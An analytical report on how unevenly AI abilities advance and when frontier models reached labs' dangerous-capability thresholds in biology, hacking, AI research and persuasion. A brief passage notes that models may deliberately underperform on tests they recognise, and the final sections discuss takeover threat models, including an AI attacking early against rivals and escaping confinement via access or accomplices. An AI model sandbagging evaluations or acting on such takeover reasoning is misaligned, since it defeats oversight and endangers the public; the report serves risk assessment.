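In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the newer and more varied data behind its index. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The drop from 80% may not mean the general factor has weakened, because the tests and models were different and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. Half the variance is still a lot for one component to explain, but particular abilities could still be well ahead of or behind the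 rest.

A second, smaller component was only borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

### Evidence that abilities improve at different rates

METR measures AI models by their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

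For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites and office programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons were growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

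In terms of the formula, computer use lagged mainly because it started at a lower level. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, closing that gap takes almost two years, which agrees with METR's estimate of the lag. The gap is also about as large as the 28-point gap in the worked example, so a gap of that size is realistic.

Self-driving lagged because it improved more slowly, and this kind of lag grows over time. If two abilities both need to improve 32-fold, or five doublings, one that doubles every four months takes 20 months, while one that doubles every 20 months takes more than eight years.

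These figures are rough because METR had to estimate how long people would take on many of the benchmarks, and it used a different method for self-driving. The lag in computer use may also be partly due to inaccurate mouse clicks, to which 75% of the failures examined on one benchmark were attributed. That weakness could disappear quickly once someone fixed it.

By 2026 there were comparable measurements for hacking, one of the dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on hacking exercises and tracked how long an exercise models could complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks. The similarity is unsurprising, since hacking draws on many of the same skills as programming.

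Only three months before that estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. For an ability five doublings from its threshold, the change shortens the forecast from 40 months to less than 24. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, so a single model can change a gap by more than half a year.

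An ability's growth rate may be easier to measure than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a shift that large would move an arrival date by about five months. If the same error affects every ability, all the dates move together and the gaps between them stay the same, but an error in only one ability's timings changes the gap between that ability and the others.

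Models are also nearing the limit of what the tests can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its older set of tasks, and AISI's longest exercise takes 12 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America reports that they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

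Recent acceleration may also have been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible growth curves for four measures of progress. Progress on the general index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index sped up when reasoning models arrived, with these models improving two to three times as fast as their predecessors. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

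WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence. It also notes that the three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If other abilities did not speed up as much, faster progress since 2024 has widened some gaps, as in the example where only the first ability's growth doubled.

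### How both can be true

Abilities can share a strong general factor and still arrive far apart, because a correlation measures whether two abilities rise together, not how close either is to its threshold. In the first table, each version of the second ability improves in a straight line, as the first ability does, so its correlation with the first over time is exactly 1 and a single factor explains all the variation. Three of the four versions still arrive two years late.

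The same point holds for any number of abilities that depend on one general level of capability, *G*. If ability *i* is at level *c*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*G*, where *c*ᵢ is its own head start or handicap and *λ*ᵢ is how strongly it responds to general progress, it becomes dangerous when

*G* = (*θ*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / *λ*ᵢ

Abilities that depend entirely on *G* can still become dangerous at different values of *G*. Persuading a voter and running a laboratory, for example, could become dangerous years apart.

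Measured correlations between abilities are high but not perfect. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These correlations are high partly because the data span many years. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, even if models released at the same time have quite different strengths.

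Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these can't be used to compare growth rates across domains, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show a sudden jump, like Mythos Preview's in cybersecurity, but not a domain slowly falling behind.

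Benchmarks may also leave out the abilities that lag. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build the cyber version. METR points out that its benchmarks barely cover the skills needed for management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Most benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. A general factor calculated from such tests reflects abilities that AI developers can easily measure and improve, so it is weaker evidence about practical laboratory skill or keeping someone's trust for months.

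According to METR, how soon AI automates research or the wider economy depends on how fast the last remaining skills improve. Similarly, how soon AI has a catastrophic combination of abilities depends on the slowest one to develop. Averages over many benchmarks reveal little about that ability, particularly if nobody has tested it.

### One ability or many

Researchers could forecast the slowest abilities more easily if they knew why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce about the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay to develop each ability.

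In the deep world, a lagging dangerous ability catches up without anyone working on it, and a company can't easily hold it back while improving the rest. In the contingent world, how fast a lagging ability improves depends on investment. Hacking would advance quickly because companies want AI that programs well. Few customers pay for help with weapons, but many pay for help with ordinary biology, which overlaps with weapons work.

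Epoch AI takes Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers the industry's heavy spending on specialised training data potentially stronger evidence, though companies might spend this money even if skills transferred well between tasks.

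The weakness in mathematics has also been shrinking. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, a difference equal to less than a month of progress at the 14-point pace. This could come from general improvement or from deliberate work on mathematics, and the scores do not show which.

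Testing models on something unusual that they have never trained on could show whether the results follow the general factor. But Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

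## Which dangerous capability thresholds models neared, 2023 to 2026

AI developers publish a system card with most major models. It describes how they tested the model, what safeguards they added and whether they think it has reached any of their capability thresholds. These cards give a dated, if imperfect, record of which dangerous abilities came first. OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its "High" threshold in biology in July 2025, in hacking in February 2026 and in AI research in November 2026. Its models have since reached the next level, "Critical", only in hacking.

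The table lists the first formal designation for each ability, plus later ones where a second developer or a higher level is involved.

| Ability | Designation | Developer | Model | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons assistance | ASL-3 protections | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Precautionary: tests could not rule the ability out |
| Biological and chemical weapons assistance | High | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Precautionary |
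| Cyber offence | High | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Precautionary, after the model passed three sets of tests |
| Cyber offence | Critical | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Benchmarks and supervised attacks on real software |
| Automation of AI research | High | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | OpenAI's own evaluations |
| Persuasion | Medium, in a category OpenAI later dropped | OpenAI | GPT-4o | August 2024 | Comparison with political messages written by people |
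| Autonomous replication | No separate designation | None | None | None | Simplified tests only |

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds, in December 2023. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even while OpenAI is using it internally. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework work similarly but set different thresholds. The next table paraphrases the main ones.

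| Ability | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons assistance | Meaningful help for a novice making a known severe threat | Help for an expert making a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole job without people | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training making known weapons. CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed for new ones | Enough help for people with limited resources to add severe expected harm |
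| Cyber offence | Removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or running new kinds of attack from a general goal | No formal threshold in its 2025 policy | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Automation of AI research | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substituting for its research staff, or dramatically accelerating progress | Substantially accelerating AI progress, or automating the work of any of its AI research teams |
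| Persuasion | None since April 2025 | None since April 2025 | None | Systematically and substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm |

Thresholds in the same column vary in how demanding they are. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give useful advice to someone who then does the laboratory work, but to reach the High threshold in hacking it must automate much of the work itself.

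### Biological and chemical weapons assistance

Models had much of the relevant knowledge well before any developer made a designation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* reviews two years of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on models released up to October 2025. Models overtook biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher than the experts. Late in 2024, they began producing laboratory protocols good enough to work. AISI also found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for one virology procedure, compared with non-experts using only the internet. The comparison covered only written plans, which someone with the necessary skills would still have to carry out.

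Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that adds stronger protection against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with expert testing and long virology tasks. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help these safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

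More than a year later, the evidence for OpenAI's designation was still indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a pass mark based on expert performance. Astra passed three, including a set of difficult virology questions on which it scored 56% against a pass mark of 31%. It failed the fourth, which tested finding errors in published protocols, with a score of 41% against a pass mark of 54%.

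One of the three passes depends on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 63% of questions about tacit knowledge correctly, below the pass mark of 80%, but it declined to answer many others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training doesn't hide what a model knows, and this raised the score to 90%. The method is sensible, but it makes the score an upper limit. OpenAI also believes that two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it concluded that it should treat Astra as High, but it added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

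The next level up concerns new weapons, and OpenAI found models further from reaching it. It used four tests of biological prediction as proxies for the ability to design something new. Astra passed none of them, and on some it barely improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, made a small net gain on the Critical-level tests and scored slightly lower on the High-level ones. Mowshowitz doubts that it deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident, partly because models may be deliberately underperforming when they recognise a test.

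Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the company's definitions. The model could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 and, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

Anthropic has repeatedly said, with varying confidence, that its strongest models fall short of CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the next model, Mythos 5.1, could not functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

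Outsiders have limited means of checking these conclusions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and points out how heavily that evidence depends on labor-intensive evaluations. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026. Whether a model can replace a rare expert also depends partly on the expert, and reasonable people could disagree about what replacing one would take.

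### Cyber offence

Hacking ability rose more steeply. In 2023, the models AISI tested could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. By 2025, a model had completed tasks that typically require more than ten years. AISI also found that models' average success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

OpenAI's models improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. Neither model received a High rating, because these exercises test isolated skills along paths that someone has prepared.

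According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the severely harmful cyber incidents OpenAI studied had each required three skills: discovering serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI chose one test for each skill. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three tests.

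A small improvement over its predecessor was enough to raise GPT-5.3-Codex's rating to High. The two models had the same capture-the-flag results, and on the consistency test, which involves flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI wrote that a model had to pass all three tests to be rated High, but that passing them did not prove it deserved the rating, because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. OpenAI applied the rating because it could no longer rule the ability out.

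OpenAI's first Critical rating came about seven months later. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated every earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released Astra two days later.

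This time the evidence included attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then watched without offering advice. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broke into it after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser version tested lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained elevated access to a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

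Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the rating depends somewhat on which systems count as hardened. The best support for the rating is OpenAI's own browser and operating-system results.

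A later AISI test supports this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports results from AISI's most demanding simulated network, which tests whether AI can mount new kinds of attack on a well-defended company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

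GPT-6 Astra's results also show two dangerous abilities improving at different rates between the same two models. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three of the biology tests for the Critical level and four hacking tests. OpenAI provisionally took scores of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75 on the three biology tests as signs of Critical ability.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
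| Biology: predicting how well altered viral shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology: predicting the effects of changes to a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Biology: predicting which animal cells a virus can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Hacking: analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Hacking: breaking out of software like that used in OpenAI's systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
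| Hacking: Irregular's challenges in real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Hacking: Irregular's long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |

The tests use different scales, so the gains can't be compared precisely. Still, one new model improved greatly on every hacking test but very little on two of the three biology tests.

### Automation of AI research

OpenAI calls this category AI self-improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High threshold in February 2026, and so was GPT-6 Astra in September. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real problems from its own research experiments that had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. Astra solved 78% of them, which was below the score that OpenAI regarded as a sign of High capability. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show that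 Astra could design and run training at the scale of its leading systems.

The rating changed eleven weeks later, on 17 November, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two models launched on the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Both models were rated Critical in hacking and High in biology. Mowshowitz thought Astra's self-improvement rating was unsurprising given its underlying abilities, and praised OpenAI for admitting it.

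Anthropic has not made an equivalent finding. It wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and had not crossed the threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. It also judged Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human staff. METR tested Mythos 5 externally, and Anthropic reported that the results were consistent with that judgement.

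The two companies could both be right, because they are measuring different things. OpenAI's High threshold requires an AI that helps every researcher as much as a good engineer would. Anthropic's requires one that could replace the researchers or greatly speed up progress. An AI might meet OpenAI's threshold long before Anthropic's. Anthropic may find it harder to dismiss the acceleration condition, since METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the company's recent speed-up.

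Google sets one threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI development and another for models that could automate it. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had reached neither.

### Persuasion and autonomous replication

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first framework, and the first in which a model rose above Low. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasive text. The model's political articles and conversations were no more persuasive overall than professionally written articles, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. Medium was well below the level that would have blocked a release under the framework.

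In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. It said it would instead handle the risk through measures including rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI therefore had no threshold for persuasion when the best experiments appeared.

The largest of the persuasion studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), whose team included AISI researchers. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, while comparison groups had no persuasive conversation. The study covered 707 issues.

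Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power, but training and instructions made more difference. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and well-chosen instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a percentage point. A system optimised for persuasion shifted people's views by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

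These are large effects for a conversation lasting a few minutes. But the participants were paid and knew they were talking to an AI, and a change on a survey scale is not the same as a changed vote. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues (2025), came closer to real elections by having models argue for actual candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points. American voters had probably heard most of the arguments already, which may explain why the effects there were smaller.

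Neither experiment shows when persuasion becomes dangerous. A fifteen-point effect might decide a close election if a campaign could get millions of people to talk to its chatbot, but be nearly harmless if it couldn't. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and has reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The threshold requires both a change in beliefs and severe harm, so a trial that measures only the change in beliefs can't show that a model has reached it.

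Autonomous replication has even less of a record. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists it as a research area rather than a category with its own threshold, although success rates on AISI's simplified replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### What the order depends on

OpenAI's ratings are the most useful for measuring gaps, since they come from one company and mostly from one framework.

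| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High (July 2025) | Hacking, High (February 2026) | 6½ months |
| Hacking, High (February 2026) | AI research, High (November 2026) | 9½ months |
| Biology, High (July 2025) | AI research, High (November 2026) | 16 months |
| Hacking, High (February 2026) | Hacking, Critical (September 2026) | 7 months |
| Hacking, Critical (September 2026) | AI research, High (November 2026) | 2½ months |

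Sixteen months is a moderate spread. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it corresponds to about 19 points of general progress. It is also more than twice the seven months that hacking took to go from High to Critical.

The order in which capabilities reached OpenAI's risk thresholds differs by level. Hacking was the last of the four categories in OpenAI's first framework to reach Medium. GPT-4o reached it for persuasion in August 2024, o1-preview for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in September, o3-mini for autonomy in January 2025, and the deep research system for hacking in February. Hacking was second to reach High, after biology, and it is the first and so far the only category at Critical. Hacking may have improved faster than the rest, as AISI's figures suggest, but OpenAI may also have spaced the levels more widely in some categories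 than in others.

Biology was the first ability to reach High, although the causes of jaggedness imply that weapons assistance should come late because physical work is slow and hard to check. One reason is that the High threshold mostly concerns what a model can tell a person, and models learn fastest in text. Biology is behind hacking, as expected, at the level that requires new designs or completing a whole process without people.

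Precaution also affects the dates. The first designations in biology and hacking date from when tests could no longer rule out the ability, possibly well before a model had it. The possible error is limited for hacking, because OpenAI thought GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the High threshold and GPT-6 Astra was already a level higher in September 2026. If both judgements are right, some model crossed the High threshold between about February and September.

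Biology has no such upper limit. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its best model as High only as a precaution, and a laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models on a core set of tasks. If the threshold for biology lies beyond GPT-6 Astra, models crossed the hacking threshold first and the order in the table is wrong. The designation for AI research was firmer, because OpenAI stated that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold.

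Some other developers' records differ from OpenAI's. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each of its main thresholds to warn that a model is getting close. Its models reached the one for hacking about two months before the one for biological and other unconventional weapons: Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the first by June 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the second in August. Anthropic's record has no equivalent threshold for hacking. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the company's formal evaluations as covering chemical and biological weapons and autonomy. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in hacking, so with a threshold like OpenAI's, Anthropic might have made a Critical designation before September 2026.

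Most of these dates also come from launches. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying externally that reached the High level for self-improvement, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier. The public learned of Astra's possible hacking ability in August only because OpenAI chose to announce it before release.

Future records may contain fewer clear dates for when models crossed thresholds. *Section 2* reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This fits the company's existing practice. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and new weapons when it believed its model had reached only the threshold for known ones. The post proposes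 keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has reduced.

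## Whether one missing ability blocks catastrophe

In November 2026, OpenAI rated its best model Critical in hacking but only High in biology and AI research. If some catastrophe required Critical ability in all three, that model could not cause it alone. Many reassuring judgements about AI depend on reasoning of this kind, the weakest-link argument:

1. A particular catastrophe requires abilities A, B, C, D and E.
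2. The AI system lacks E.
3. Nothing else supplies E.
4. The system therefore cannot cause that catastrophe yet.

E is the gating ability, the only one in a catastrophic combination that is still missing. The conclusion follows from the three statements before it, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them. But the conclusion covers only one catastrophe and holds only while E is missing, and the risk could jump when E arrives.

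### Conjunctive and disjunctive risk

A risk is conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions to hold together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, gives an example of each. Carlsmith modelled existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all be true, while Soares thinks of AI risk as a set of conditions, any of which could cause catastrophe.

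A conjunctive disaster requires all of its conditions, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. If a disaster requires ability E, and there is a 2% chance that a system has E, the chance of disaster is at most 2%. One dependable obstacle is therefore enough to prevent a conjunctive disaster. A disjunctive disaster requires only one of its conditions, so it is at least as likely as the most likely of them, and preventing it means blocking every route to it.

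Most real risks involve both abilities that are dangerous only in combination and alternative routes to the same harm. For example, a disaster might happen if a system has both ability A and ability B, or if it has ability C. Showing that the system lacks A rules out the first route but leaves the route through C open.

A risk that requires several conditions is hard to estimate because the conditions may not be independent. If two abilities each have a 50% chance of being present in next year's best model, the chance of both is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always arrive together. Scores on different AI tests tend to rise together, so multiplying separate estimates for each ability will probably give an answer that is too low. The error grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all being true if they are independent, compared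 with 80% if they always occur together.

### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer published a model in 1993 of work in which one bad step can ruin everything. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a firm makes a product through *n* tasks with one worker on each. Worker *i* has a skill *q*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving out capital, the firm's expected output is

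*y* = *nB* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is the output per worker if everyone works perfectly. Because the skills multiply, a worker with a skill of 0.5 halves the value of everybody else's work. Kremer also assumed that a firm can't make up for one poor worker by hiring several more like them. He used the model to help explain why highly skilled people tend to work with each other and why wages differ so much between countries.

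The same multiplication applies to an attack or takeover attempt with several steps. If the steps are independent and each gets one try, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A plan with four steps that each have a 0.9 chance of working and a fifth that has a 0.1 chance would succeed about 7% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066). The table shows how several changes would affect this chance.

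| Change to the plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Make the four strong steps perfect | 0.10 |
| Raise the weak step to 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Allow up to twenty tries at the weak step | 0.58 |
| Add two more independent plans with the same chance | 0.18 |
| Add two more plans that depend on the same weak step | 0.10 |

Improving the steps the system already does well hardly helps. Perfecting all four adds about three percentage points, while fixing the one weak step adds more than fifty. This is the main insight behind the weakest-link argument, and a reason to watch the worst of the required abilities more closely than their average.

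The other rows show how this reassurance can disappear even if the weak ability does not improve. Kremer's firm gets one chance at each task, but an attacker may be able to repeat a failed step until it works. Having several independent routes also raises the chance of success. With three, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.066)³, or about 0.18. But if all the routes depend on the same uncertain step, they succeed or fail largely together, and adding more cannot raise the chance above 0.10, the chance that the shared step works.

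In the arithmetic behind Musheno's ladders, the gain from fixing a weak step depends on the chance of completing the other steps. If someone has only a 30% chance of completing each of the other four, raising the chance for the weak step from 10% to 90% increases the overall chance of success from about 0.08% to 0.7%.

The example also shows that a weak ability is different from an absent one. A 7% chance of a pandemic would be an emergency, even though a factory that worked only 7% of the time would close. The strict argument holds only if the weak step's chance of success is zero, or so low that even many attempts would probably all fail.

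### Several routes to disaster

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2018 that people had concentrated too much on the scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. An AI could take over without being better than people at everything, as long as it had the abilities that a takeover requires, which Sotala called crucial capabilities. He discussed social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and assumed there were others. Different combinations of them might be enough.

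On this view, many of the weaknesses in a jagged profile are irrelevant to safety. A model that miscounts coffee mugs in a picture is just as dangerous, unless causing the catastrophe requires counting things in pictures. Critics of superintelligence sometimes object that intelligence has many dimensions, so calling a system simply "smarter" makes little sense. Sotala answers that a system would only have to be strong on the dimensions that matter.

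Sotala also distinguished two levels of power. A decisive strategic advantage, the level in Carlsmith's account of the critical try, is enough to take complete control of the world. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which Sotala defined as one that could kill at least ten million people. Even if an evaluator showed convincingly that a system lacked an ability it would need to control the world, such as running an economy without people, the system could still be capable of killing ten million.

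Sotala argues that an AI might attack before it is likely to win because waiting can be dangerous if it has rivals. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of taking over today and would have a 60% chance in two years, but there is a 95% chance that another system will take over first. Waiting gives it only a 3% chance, so it does better by acting now. The attempt would probably fail, but it could still do terrible damage. A system might also aim for something short of conquest, such as enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs. A catastrophe that leaves most people alive could weaken governments and make the next dangerous system harder to contain.

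Sotala's scenarios predate modern language models, and he offered them as possibilities without estimating how likely they were. Additional routes raise the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that each has a realistic chance of succeeding, and they add much less if they share an obstacle, as the table shows. For example, several routes to an engineered pandemic might all require the same practical laboratory skill.

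### Who or what could supply the missing ability

The claim that nothing else supplies the missing ability is often the hardest to defend, because evaluators usually test a model by itself. In use, the model's user, someone it hires or another AI system may have the skill it lacks. Some systems might also acquire the ability themselves, for instance by improving their own training.

Access can also replace ability, including the ability to escape confinement. Somebody with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a catastrophic war without unusual intelligence. An AI system already in charge of something important would likewise need less skill than one that had to break in. Sotala lists reasons why people might give a system freedom to act, such as commercial pressure, criminal motives, a belief that it deserves to be free, and misplaced confidence that it is safe. A company could also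 keep a system formally confined but follow all its advice because the advice had always been right.

Relying on outsiders adds steps to a system's plan, though, and each step can fail. A knowing accomplice has to be willing to help, and may make mistakes or go to the police. A laboratory that asks customers what they want and why could refuse the order. If a plan has a 66% chance of working once one missing skill is supplied, and a hired expert has a 50% chance of supplying it without exposing the plan, the overall chance is about 33%. That is half of what it would be with perfect help, but five times the chance in the original example.

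Outsiders may also later become able to supply an ability the model lacks, for example through a new biology tool, a cheaper robot or a careless business partner. An assessment that was right on the day of release can then become wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

### How much ability is enough

How skilled an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the defences it has to overcome. Sotala gives the example of biological warfare, where the skill needed depends on how well the world can defend itself against an outbreak. Good disease surveillance and ample protective equipment make a population harder to harm. In the notation used earlier for arrival dates, better defences raise the threshold *θ*, so an ability that was once sufficient may no longer be.

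The same model can therefore be too weak for one target and strong enough for another. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest hacking challenges, but a hospital that has not updated its software in years is a much easier target. If the catastrophe consists of many small attacks at once, the model needs only enough hacking ability to breach ordinary organisations.

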